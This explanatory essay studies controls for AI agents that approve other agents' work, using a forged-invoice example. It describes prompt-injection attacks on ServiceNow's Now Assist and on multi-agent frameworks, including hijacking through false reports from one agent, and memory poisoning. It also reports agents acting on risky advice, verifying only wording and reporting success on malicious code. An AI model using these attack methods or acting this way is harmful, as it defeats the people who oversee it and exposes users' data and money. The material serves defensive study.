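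Another GitHub option removes a human check earlier in the process by letting workflows run on Copilot's changes without a person's approval, which is required by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced the setting in March. It covers permission to run code, not to merge it, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot could then gain write access to the repository. An organisation that uses this setting and also counts approvals from Actions may have recreated the conditions of the 2021 loophole, with an agent as the author.

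These cases have the same gap. GitHub traces Copilot's change back to the person who asked for it, then compares that person with the approving account. This works when the approver is human, because the account holder normally makes the decision. When the approver is an agent, somebody also has to trace the approval back to whoever started that agent and wrote its instructions.

### Two people who rely on the same agent

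Suppose one developer asks Copilot for a change and a colleague approves it. GitHub counts the approval because the colleague is neither *w* nor *r*. But every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count as an approval, but a busy colleague can read it and click "approve" without reading the code.

Tracing both sides would not reveal this, because two people did make separate decisions to act. GitHub's record of the approval looks the same whether the colleague spent an hour on the code or ten seconds on Copilot's summary. The arrangement is still stronger than letting Copilot approve its own work, since the colleague can notice something odd and is answerable for the result. How much the colleague's review adds depends on whether it covers anything Copilot hasn't already judged.

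### Applying the test to the supplier payment

In the payment example, the orchestrator starts agent I when an invoice arrives and starts agent A when agent I has finished. If the payment system compares only accounts, A's approval counts. If it traces both agents to whoever set them running, it finds the orchestrator twice and should reject the approval. Some other arrangements would give these results:

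| Who starts I | Who starts A and controls its instructions | Does A's approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| A purchasing clerk | The same clerk | No |
| A nightly schedule that the finance manager controls | Another schedule that the finance manager controls | No |
| A purchasing clerk | The payment system, under instructions that the treasury team controls | Yes |

In the last arrangement, the clerk's request leads to A's review, since the payment system starts A whenever a payment arrives. That alone shouldn't disqualify A, because every approval follows a request, just as a human colleague reviews a pull request only after someone has opened it. The clerk can't choose A's instructions, replace A with another approver or run A again after a refusal, and those limits matter more than what triggers the review.

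The company also has to decide how far back to trace. The purchasing clerk and the treasury team work for the same chief executive, so tracing far enough will always lead to a common cause. A practical place to stop is the first person or program on each side that can start, instruct or rerun the agent without anyone else's agreement. The orchestrator can restart A with a different prompt without anyone's agreement, but the chief executive would have to ask the treasury team to change A's instructions, and the team could refuse or report the request.

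The payment system can apply this test only if it records more than the two agent accounts. GitHub's audit log is a useful model because it records the user, whether the actor is an agent, and the agent's session number. An equivalent payment record would include the names of the people who started I and A, and the system would compare those names before releasing the money.

It is harder to include the forger in such a record, because a stranger can start agent I by sending an invoice, whereas Copilot cloud agent takes requests only from people who already have write access. The company could require an employee to start any payment that involves new bank details, and bar that employee from controlling A or personally approving the payment. The request would then come from a known person, who would have a chance to question the email. But if the employee accepts the email, the payment will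 still pass A's check against the altered supplier register.

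## ServiceNow's agent teams and the orchestrator as a shared instruction channel

A payment system's record of who started agent A doesn't show what other agents can instruct A to do while it is running. ServiceNow, which sells software for help desks and other internal company services, also sells AI agents under the name Now Assist. By default, these agents can find one another and pass work to each other. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to make a powerful agent act on text that an ordinary user had written in a help-desk ticket.

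### How a ticket reached a privileged agent

According to AppOmni, three conditions let Now Assist agents call one another, and the default settings met all of them:

- The language model behind the agents must support discovery. ServiceNow's own model, the default, supports it, and so does the Azure OpenAI model that customers can choose instead.
- The agents must belong to the same team. Now Assist automatically forms a team from all the agents that a company deploys to one channel, such as a chat assistant.
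- The agents must be discoverable, and publishing an agent makes it so.

Two background components then coordinate the agents. An engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When the engine needs help with a task, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable agent. AppOmni says most users, and even many administrators, don't know these components exist.

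Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested the arrangement with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises help-desk tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He submitted a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it, using an ordinary account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, the system brought in the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the submitted one, where the ordinary user could see them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

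Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, unless the company configures them otherwise. The administrator could read the restricted ticket, so the access rules let the agents read it too, even though the person who wrote the instructions could not. Both agents had the same authority in this test and differed only in their tools, and that difference gave little protection once one agent could call the other.

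This is the confused deputy problem from Dantuluri and Sundi's list of threats. Norm Hardy named it in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of a billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote billing records that the user had no right to change. It broke no permission rule, so a permissions table doesn't reveal the problem.

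Suppose the company built agents I and A in Now Assist with these defaults, and the forged invoice replaces the ticket. Agent I has no tool for confirming payments, but the Orchestrator can find agent A, which has one. If the finance manager started the run, both agents act with the finance manager's privileges, so the payment system may treat them as one user, though the company believes it has two. Giving agent A its own account would fix that, but the payment system would still accept a confirmation that agent A gave only because agent I requested it.

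### ServiceNow's answer and the settings that help

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This is defensible, since customers can change the settings and presumably want agents that can find help by themselves. But a company relying on the boundary between two agents would have had to know that publishing them to the same channel removed it.

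ServiceNow did treat another flaw in the product, also discovered through AppOmni's research, as a vulnerability. CyberScoop reported that the company patched Now Assist AI Agents and a related programming interface, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The patch didn't concern the default team settings. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists those settings as risk research, not as an incident.

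AppOmni recommends running tools that can alter records or send email in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action first, and keeping disabled a system setting that can override supervision. It also recommends dividing agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs, so that a harmless agent can't reach a powerful one. These changes only require customers to adjust ServiceNow's own settings. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring, for which it sells a product.

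ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, written for developers, requires an access rule for every agent and every multi-agent workflow. It lets developers choose the account a workflow runs under and sets workflows by default to a "copilot" mode, a name that suggests a person stays involved. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* also describes activity logs and a monitoring model that looks for prompt injection.

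The access rule would not have stopped Costello's test, because the administrator who started the first agent was allowed to use both agents. A restricted account might have stopped it by keeping the second agent from reading the other ticket. A restricted account helps less with payments, because A's account must be able to confirm them.

Separate teams would therefore help the payment process more than any other setting on these lists. If agent I can't find or message agent A, it can't send A the forger's sentence in a message. A still has to learn which payment to review, so some information must pass between them. If the payment record has a free-text comments field, agent I could copy the sentence there, so the company should pass A only fixed fields such as the supplier's number, the amount and the account. Supervised mode would also protect the money, but the person reviewing A's action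 would then be the real approver.

### Trust in a colleague's report

Other agent systems have the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports an attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, using OpenAI and Google models from 2024. The paper calls the attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next. An agent read a malicious web page or file and passed on false information about the state of its task. The orchestrator treated this as an ordinary progress report and gave the next step to an agent that could run code, and that agent ran the attacker's program.

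In the main web test, Triedman and colleagues report that hijacking attacks succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average across models, depending on the orchestrator. Their model-by-model figures for AutoGen average higher, at about 67% to 77%. AutoGen with GPT-4o-mini was hijacked in every run when the agents took turns in a fixed order, so a company can't assume that always running I first and A second will prevent hijacking. Older prompt injections, which simply told an agent to do something harmful, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

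Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents. A system that delegates work has to rely on reports of how the work went, and the frameworks treated those reports as trustworthy because they came from the system's own agents. A model that would have refused a request from a web page accepted it once another agent had repeated it. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a later paper on agents that start other agents, cites earlier research with the same effect, in which models resisted a direct injection but gave in when another agent made the identical request.

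A refusal by one agent didn't always protect the system either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. A file-reading agent then wrote some with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, an agent recognised the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to proceed.

In the payment process, agent I's message that the supplier has changed banks is such a report. Agent I may faithfully relay what the email said. But by the time the orchestrator puts the message into agent A's instructions, nothing marks it as a claim from an unknown sender, and agent A receives it from the component it is supposed to obey.

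### Replications and defences in 2026

The 2025 success rates come from models that are now old, but researchers have since reproduced the mechanism. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in AutoGen and in versions of AutoGen and MetaGPT that run on AIOS, an operating system for agents. In the paper's main example, a search agent from an untrusted developer had no access to a household's smart lock, but it messaged the lock's agent, which opened the door. A legitimate search agent could do the same after reading a malicious page. The paper reports no success rates for these demonstrations.

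Ji and colleagues also built a defence called SEAgent, which records the flow of information among users, agents and tools as a graph. Before a sensitive tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths, such as one that leads from an untrusted agent to the tool through any number of other agents. This check doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent, but those tests used single agents. For multi-agent teams, Ji and colleagues showed only that the rules would block the smart-lock attack, and they switched the rules off when measuring how well the teams completed ordinary work.

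One of SEAgent's rules blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. It would stop the forged supplier payment, but also every genuine payment that begins with an emailed invoice. The company could have the software ask a person instead, but that person can choose to allow the same path permanently, and the next forged invoice would follow it. SEAgent also records each tool call as a separate point in the graph, so if A learned the new account number only by looking in the register, the graph might not connect A's decision to the email that I had read.

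The approver doesn't always accept a forged report. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents, including a Researcher that fetched documents, a Validator that reviewed the request and an Executor that carried it out. They planted a false claim of prior approval in the documents and ran 60 tasks three times with one model, Gemma 4. Even without further protection, the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it became so cautious that it also blocked 59% of the legitimate ones. The false claim was conspicuous, and they warn that a more plausible one might succeed.

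When another agent removed such claims before they reached the Validator, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. (The 49% comes from a version with further protections, which can't explain the improvement from 59%.) The Validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but a separate policy check stopped them. A finance department whose approver rejected half of its genuine invoices would probably loosen the approver's instructions, and the approver could then reject fewer genuine invoices but approve some bad ones.

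They also replaced the Validator with a routine that forged every approval. Without protection, all the unsafe actions went through. Requiring a signed approval made no difference when the attacker had the signing key. An independent check stopped all the unsafe actions by comparing each action and the resources it used with a written list of what was permitted. That check would let the forged payment through if the list simply allowed supplier payments.

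The evidence from 2026 therefore supports limiting which messages can lead to a payment, but it is weaker on whether an approver can recognise a bad message. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, addresses the second problem. It tested 16 agent systems, with orchestrators including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each orchestrator could consult four sub-agents, one of which had secretly been given a risky goal. When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72% of cases, on average across the systems.

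The labels shown to the orchestrator affected which sub-agents it consulted. When the researchers reversed the labels that identified which sub-agents came from the orchestrator's own model family, the share of tasks in which it obtained the risky answer rose from 26% to 75%. When they gave one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, proof that the displayed identities were genuine, the score for harm at the end of the task (0 to 100) rose under all three software frameworks: from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and, negligibly, from 16.7 to 16.9. Hiding the labels improved most of their measures but reduced final harm under only one framework.

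This result limits what attested accounts can achieve for agents I and A. Proof that a message came from agent I doesn't show whether the supplier changed banks, and an orchestrator may give the message more weight because the sender is genuine.

### A check that covered only the wording

An orchestrator can also weaken a check without passing on any false report. In one run that Mao and colleagues describe, the user asked GPT-5.6-Sol, the orchestrator, to add a harmless rule to a memory file that agents consult in later sessions. The orchestrator had one agent write the rule and another verify its exact text, placement and format. In the next session, the user asked to replace the rule with one that skipped permission checks for system directories. The first agent made the change, and the verifier again confirmed the wording and placement but didn't assess what the rule would do.

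In a third session, the user asked to see a file containing the system's password data. Both agents advised against it, and the orchestrator didn't open the file. But the dangerous rule stayed in the memory file because nobody revisited it.

This single run doesn't establish how often orchestrators set narrow checks. One of the four available sub-agents had a hidden harmful goal, and the account of the run doesn't identify which. If it was the verifier, it may have had another reason to ignore the rule's effect. But even an honest verifier could have given the same answer, since the text matched the request.

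The same thing can happen in the payment process. Whoever writes A's question chooses which facts can change A's answer. For the forged invoice, after agent I has updated the register, accurate answers would look like this:

| What the orchestrator asks A | A's accurate answer |
|---|---|
| Are all the required fields complete? | Yes |
| Does the amount match the invoice? | Yes |
| Does the account number match the supplier register? | Yes |
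| Did the supplier confirm the new account through a contact we already had? | No |

Only the answer to the last question differs between this payment and a genuine one. A more capable model would answer the first three more reliably, but the payment would still go through.

Losses can be calculated as they were for a shared fault. Suppose that of the 200 bad payments in the earlier example, 120 have a wrong amount and 80 have a false bank account. The orchestrator asks A only to compare amounts with purchase orders, and A misses 10% of the wrong amounts. A would then approve 92 bad payments: 12 with wrong amounts and all 80 with false accounts. Even an approver that made no mistakes would approve those 80 if given the same instruction. If A could also check the accounts independently, with the same 10% miss rate, only 20 bad payments would pass.

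A could check more than it was asked to, as a conscientious clerk might. Language models sometimes do this, but a company can't count on it, especially if the orchestrator accepts only "approve" or "reject" as an answer. Narrow questions are still useful because they cost less to run and are easier to test, while a vague instruction to check everything may produce a vague review. The problem arises when the component responsible for completing the payment also determines what the review leaves out.

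It can do so without bad intent. An orchestrator that has read agent I's report may sensibly conclude that the bank details are settled and ask A to check the amount. A forger who can't instruct A could therefore still influence what A is asked to check, because the email affects I's report, which the orchestrator uses to write A's task.

The scope of a check also includes the material and tools that the checker receives. In another run, Mao and colleagues had agents summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. The first agent deleted the file. The orchestrator sent a second agent to verify the summary, and that agent fetched the same page, confirmed the headings and topics, and also followed the deletion instruction. The forger's text can reach A directly if A reads the original invoice, while reading only I's summary leaves A dependent on what I included. Passing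 A only the invoice's fixed fields avoids the injected sentence, but A then needs another source to check whether the account number is correct.

Requiring more checks doesn't solve this by itself. Mao and colleagues required a verification step before any change to the workspace. Under two of the frameworks, six of their eight measures of vulnerability improved. Under the third, OpenClaw, six of the eight got worse, even though the share of tasks whose check finished in time rose from 67% to 76%. A company that counted completed reviews would have recorded an improvement. OpenClaw often failed to return the sub-agents' answers to the orchestrator, and a safer answer was visible in only 20% of its tasks, compared with 66% under the best framework.

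The treasury team could instead write A's questions, including one about how the supplier confirmed any new account, and store them where the orchestrator can't edit them. The payment system would send A the payment's fields, require an answer to each question, and treat "cannot tell" as a refusal. The orchestrator could still recommend more checks but not remove the question about the bank account.

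## Faults in shared prompts, memory and test harnesses

A fixed question about the bank account protects the payment only if agent A can find the right answer. Agent A works from a prompt, may look facts up in a memory that agent I also writes to, and returns its verdict through software that somebody else wrote. In 2026, three research teams reported faults in components like these, none caused by an attacker, in systems where AI models checked other models' work.

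### A prompt with the same flaw for two models

In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for checks on actions such as restarting a job or changing the structure of a database. An agent proposes an action, and verifier models approve or reject it after reading a data source. The two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, come from different companies.

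In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that the prompts for both verifiers treated any version change as a failure. Versions also change for harmless reasons, so this fault leads to wrong refusals. Replacing one model with the other would not have removed it, because the flaw was in the instructions. The team corrected the prompt once before the main experiment, adding that a version difference alone is no reason to reject. That experiment compared the benefit of a second model with that of a second data source. The team doesn't report how many safe actions the first prompts rejected, so the pilot is evidence that such a fault can occur, but not of how much damage it does.

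In the payment example, suppose the prompt requires approver A to reject any payment whose account number differs from the supplier's last one. If 98 of the 9,800 good payments follow a genuine change of bank, A refuses all 98, and so does a second approver that runs on a different model with the same prompt. A shared prompt can also lead both approvers to accept bad payments, for instance by describing the supplier register as already verified. The company would probably notice the refusals sooner, since suppliers complain when their money doesn't arrive.

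A pilot can reveal this kind of fault only if it includes good payments. If the company tests A on planted errors alone, an approver that rejects everything gets a perfect score.

In some systems, agents share a whole prompt, not just its wording. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a single model call chose the actions of every robot in a team. When the researchers planted an instruction in one robot's observations, another robot acted on it in three of five runs. Using a separate call for each robot stopped the instruction from spreading, although a robot could still follow an instruction in its own observations. Five runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that instructions can spread this way, so an orchestrator shouldn't save money by having one call handle both I and A.

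### A test harness that failed correct programs

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had one AI agent, the builder, write programs for three small web services, while verifier agents wrote tests for them. The test harness, the software that runs tests and collects the results, had a release gate that blocked any program with a failed test. Their main question was whether a verifier in a fresh session finds faults that the builder's own tests miss.

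The harness called every test without arguments, but many of the verifiers' tests needed them because they were written to run several times with different inputs. These tests crashed on every program, including the reference version the researchers used as the standard of correctness, and the harness reported each crash as a failed test. This affected 282 of the 323 verifier tests the researchers had counted as invalid.

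Every final program was correct, so every block was a wrong refusal. Sion and April later rescored the same tests with the harness repaired:

| Who wrote the tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | Blocked after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude verifier, from the specification only | 13 | 6 |
| Claude verifier, with access to the code | 11 | 6 |
| Claude verifier, in both stages | 14 | 8 |
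| GPT-5.5 verifier, in both stages | 4 | 0 |

All four blocks in the GPT-5.5 row came from the harness, which both companies' models depended on. Most of Claude's remaining blocks came from tests based on a misreading of the specification. Such tests made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of those the verifiers wrote, but a gate that requires every test to pass will block a program that fails even one.

The system described each failure to the builder, which could reject a complaint that contradicted the specification. In one run, a builder exposed the fault by replying that the tests had crashed because the harness hadn't supplied their arguments, and it left its program unchanged. None of the false complaints led a builder to break a correct program. Sion and April recommend that a harness reject any test it can't run instead of reporting a failure.

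The payment company could similarly tell agent I why agent A refused a payment and let agent I dispute the reason. The dispute should go to a person on the treasury team, because arguing with agent A would give agent I another way to influence the decision.

Sion and April also used one prompt template for every role. They report no fault in it, but a flaw that affected all of them equally would have been hard to detect by comparing the roles.

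### Errors recorded as refusals

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) traced every model call in a system that searches for mathematical proofs. The system works on an open problem in which two people communicate by exchanging bits while an adversary erases some of them. It tries to find the largest fraction of the bits the adversary can erase without stopping the message from getting through.

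When a prover agent writes an attempt and claims it is complete, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and the system accepts it only if all three approve. If a reviewer crashes or returns an answer that the software can't read, the software records a rejection. Both rules are cautious, but together they let one broken reviewer block every attempt.

Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. In ten of them, the software received an unreadable answer or an error from Claude and counted it as a vote against, so no proof could have passed. The runs finished normally, and nothing warned the operators. The researchers found the problem in the traces and suspect a fault in how the software parsed Claude's answers, though they haven't confirmed it.

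The fault probably changed no verdict in these runs, because GPT answered all twelve times and never approved. But in those ten cases the system would have refused even a correct proof. Dropping the unanimity rule altogether could have led the system to accept three attempts that Gemini approved and GPT rejected, each of which claimed to solve the problem.

The payment system should still hold the money when A doesn't answer, but it should record this separately from a refusal and alert someone, because otherwise a broken approver looks the same as one that rejects many payments.

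### Corrections that became facts

The proof system also had a fault in its memory, a library that provers in all three runs shared. It worked like this:

1. A prover claims a proof, and a reviewer rejects it. In one case, the reviewer pointed out that balancing p against 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, whereas the prover had claimed 5/8.
2. Another model, the extractor, searches both the attempt and the reviews for lemmas, which are small results that later proofs can reuse. It may keep only what the text both states and proves.
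3. The reviewer's calculation passes this test. The extractor saves it but leaves out that it belongs to the refutation of a failed proof.
4. A later prover consults the library and receives the calculation as an established result about the problem.

The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but storing the correction as a finding was a mistake because the equation came from an argument the reviewers had just rejected. Of the 93 lemmas the system added, 24 came from reviews. Provers received 1,469 answers from the library, and 174 (11.8%) cited at least one of those 24 lemmas.

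Nearly all of the 174 answers went to the run that used GPT-5.4 as its prover. That run never produced an attempt for the reviewers, so it got these lemmas from the other runs through the shared library.

Xu, Zheng and Han measured exposure but not harm. They didn't rerun the system without the 24 lemmas, so nobody knows whether the lemmas misled a prover. The lemmas caused no known wrong approval or refusal, and some of them were true but useless. The other 69 lemmas came from unverified proof attempts, so they weren't necessarily better.

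The extractor took far fewer lemmas from bad proofs, averaging 0.25 from each of eight deliberately fabricated attempts and 3.82 from each genuine one. The designers had guarded the library against misleading material from the provers but had not considered that reviewers could also introduce it. They suggest leaving reviews out of the library, or labelling each lemma with its role in the argument. The system already stored links from lemmas to their sources but never used them to decide what to keep.

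Software that scores agents can confuse reporting an error with making one. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this fault in a study of travel-planning agents. An agent that correctly reported a teammate's mistake could therefore get a worse score for doing so.

### Several agents reading one memory

The proof traces don't show how readily an agent believes what it finds in a shared memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested this without an attacker. They gave six agents various sources, some of them false, and let the agents read and write to a shared memory for six rounds. A separate agent, the reader, then answered a question using only that memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

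When the store held one false claim and no true claim to contradict it, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. When the store was empty, the reader always declined to answer. The reader had no other source to check, which makes the high rate less surprising. Agent A is in the same position if a stored note is its only evidence about a phone call.

A true claim in the store helped, but how much depended on the model. When the store held one true claim and one false one, Claude still mentioned the false claim in 16% of tests and Qwen in 60%, sometimes alongside the true one.

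The researchers also compared rules for deciding what may enter the store. The best rule admitted a claim only if its source was labelled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, the reader adopted a false claim in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under other rules that still let the reader answer. But when a reworded copy of a false claim carried an authoritative label, the reader adopted it 70% of the time. Requiring two independent sources blocked exact copies but missed most reworded ones.

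An agent may also trust a stored record more than another agent's statement. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) found that, on one benchmark, false information misled a team of three agents in 60.2% of cases when it came from the team's shared records and in 18.1% when an agent stated it directly.

An agent can make mistakes by applying a true note in the wrong context. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied single agents that served several users. One user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the agent later applied that meaning to another user's question about the calendar year. Such harmless notes changed later results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose notes and questions that were likely to conflict, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Cleaning the notes before storing them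 cut the rate to 6% in a messaging system but only to 33% in one of the hospital databases, where the stored records included program code.

### The note about a phone call

Suppose the forged email says that someone at the company has already confirmed the new account by phone. Agent I summarises the email in the shared memory as "bank change already verified by phone". A has to answer the treasury team's fixed list of questions, including whether the supplier confirmed the account through a contact the company already had. A searches the memory, finds the note and answers yes.

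The note could also be true but old. If an employee phoned the supplier about a different bank change in March, A may treat that call as verification of the forged request in June. In either case, A has received no new evidence, and a second note that I copied from the first would add none.

In the earlier example, an approver that missed 10% of both wrong amounts and false accounts let through 20 of the 200 bad payments. If false notes cover 40 of the 80 false accounts and A accepts them 98% of the time, about 55 bad payments get through: 39 because of the notes, 4 from the other 40 false accounts and 12 with wrong amounts. The 98% rate is for the case where A has no other source, as in the experiment.

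### Separate stores

The company can give I and A separate memories, so that A never sees I's note. This is safer than telling A to ignore it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents used one another's notes without any instruction to do so. Once an agent saw another's entry in a directory listing, it read the entry in 98% of cases.

Agents with separate memories can still influence one another through shared files and tools. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which some agents passed goals to later agents through shared files after the researchers had disabled their memory. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives the example of an agent that registers a date-formatting tool with its own preferences. A second agent calls the tool by name and gets dates in the wrong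 format, although the two agents never exchanged data directly. In the payment process, the supplier register and the payment's comments field could also pass information between agents.

A private memory can also fill with false records without any attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent answered questions from its stored records and saved each answer as a new record, and the store could become 99% false. If A saves "account approved" after one mistake, it may later treat that record as evidence.

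### Write permissions

Alternatively, agents I and A can share a memory in which only the treasury team may record a bank account as verified. Agent I could still save working notes in a part that A doesn't read. The restriction on I achieves little, though, if the orchestrator has permission to copy those notes into the part A reads.

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version that had private and shared memories and checked each item whenever an agent saved, retrieved or shared it. In one set of tests with planted false memories, the defence succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a filter that acted only on retrieval. Their system learned which memories to distrust from the benchmark's correct answers. A company paying an invoice has no such answers and may not discover a fraud for weeks.

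Permissions control who can write a note, not whether the note is correct. A treasury agent with permission to record verifications could make the same mistake as me if it read the same email. Filtering by relevance doesn't help because a false claim can be just as relevant and recent as the true one, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out. Checking the note against its source also fails here, because the email does say that someone confirmed the account. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a published consistency check and found that it let through false claims when the cited sources supported them.

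### Source labels

A label can record that the claim about the phone call came from an unknown sender, which I's summary leaves out. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how summaries lose this information, so that an agent saves content from a web page or email as though it were the user's own history or an approved procedure. In the paper's synthetic tests, summaries by the model Qwen2.5-14B led an unprotected agent to take an unauthorised high-risk action in 93% of cases.

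Their defence stores the source of each memory in fields that the agents can't edit. A claim can have no more authority than its least trustworthy source, unless the platform has recorded a confirmation for the specific action. Before a payment, software checks those fields and ignores the memory's wording, so writing "user-confirmed" in a note has no effect. In the tests, the defence let through no unauthorised actions and still allowed actions that users had confirmed.

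For the supplier payment, agent I's note would be labelled "external email", and the payment system would not accept it as verification. An employee who phoned the supplier would record the call in a separate form, with their name, the date and the account number. Tying the record to one account number would also stop agent A from reusing the check from March.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that forged or mistaken labels defeat their system, and they do not cover attacks that trick a real person into confirming something. An employee might phone the number in the forged email, speak to the forger and honestly record that the supplier had confirmed the account. The form should therefore also state which number the employee called and where the company got it, and the payment system should reject any number that arrived with the request.

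## The Bybit theft and separate signers who relied on one interface

On 21 February 2025, three signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit each had a separate key, but all reviewed a transfer on the same website, which hackers had altered. They were in a similar position to an employee who is separate from everyone else in the payment process but phones the forger and honestly records whatever the forger says. No AI agents were involved in the theft. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion. The theft remained the largest in cryptocurrency until October 2026, when a breach at the exchange Binance affected about $6.34 billion, according to FintecDaily's *加密交易所Bybit拒绝公布针对14亿美元黑客事件的完整报告* (2026).

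### How several people control one wallet

Whoever can sign for cryptocurrency can spend it. A signer uses a private key, a long random number, to produce a signature that anyone can check without seeing the key. Many signers keep the key on a hardware wallet, a small device that displays a transaction on its own screen and signs it when the owner approves.

Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that exchanges pay daily withdrawals from a "hot" wallet, whose key is on a connected computer, and keep larger sums in a "cold" wallet that requires some manual step. Bybit's cold wallet was a multi-signature wallet, in which a program on the blockchain holds the money and releases it only when at least M of N listed signers have signed the same transaction. A thief who steals one key cannot take the money. The program therefore enforces segregation of duties with k = M.

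Bybit's wallet needed three signatures, so no one at Bybit could make such a transfer alone. Curvegrid puts the total number of signers at six, while ChainCatcher's *The Bybit theft incident has taken a mysterious turn!* describes three signers who all had to sign. Either way, three people signed. One was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. The others were also executives, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report.

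A company called Safe supplied the wallet's software and ran the website where customers used it. One signer proposes and signs a transaction there, and the others then see it waiting for their approval.

### How the attackers altered the website

Bybit (2025) and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) both traced the attack to a Safe developer whose computer or credentials the attackers had compromised. The attackers used this access to reach the cloud storage that held the website's code, where they added a script. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the forensic company Sygnia found the altered code in saved browser files, and that somebody removed it from Safe's storage two minutes after the attack.

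Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the script did when a signer pressed the button:

1. It checked whether the transaction came from Bybit's wallet. For other customers, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the intended transfer.
3. It replaced the destination, amount, instructions and type of operation with the attackers' own, and sent the result to the signer's device.
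4. After the signer approved, it put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer would also see the intended transfer.

Safe's wallets keep their rules in a separate program and store only that program's address. The substituted transaction used an operation called delegatecall, which runs another program's code with the power to change the wallet's own records. The attackers' code had a function called "transfer", but it moved no money and only overwrote the stored address with that of another program they had written. The new program let the attackers empty the wallet without any more signatures.

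The wallet correctly found the three signatures valid, because the signers' own keys had signed exactly the transaction that ran. Bybit said outside investigators had found no compromise of its systems, and Safe said they had found no flaw in its wallet programs or source code. Both statements are compatible with the theft, because the attackers had changed the copy of the website that Safe was serving to customers and left the published source code alone.

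The public record is still incomplete. EconoTimes' *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private* (2026) reported in November that Bybit had finished a full review but would not release it, saying the details could help attackers.

### What the website and the devices showed

The best evidence of what a signer saw is Zhou's account in a livestream two hours after the theft, which the security company CertiK summarises. He was the last to sign. The website's address was genuine, and the page showed the correct destination and transaction data. The altered data went to his Ledger hardware wallet, and he didn't check it there before signing.

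Checking might not have helped him. Marc (2026), in *What Blind Signing Actually Means*, says that the Ledger shows two hashes for anything more complex than a simple transfer. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and changing any detail of the data produces a different string. Nobody can read the destination or the type of operation from a hash. Curvegrid likewise says the basic Ledger models couldn't decode a Safe transaction.

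Some other devices can display the individual fields. On one of those, a careful signer could have seen an unfamiliar destination, an amount of zero and "operation: 1", the code for delegatecall. But Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had made a legitimate transfer using delegatecall in January, so the code alone might not have alarmed anyone. Devices can also show too much detail. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* includes a picture of a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a Safe transaction for its owner to verify, with more to follow.

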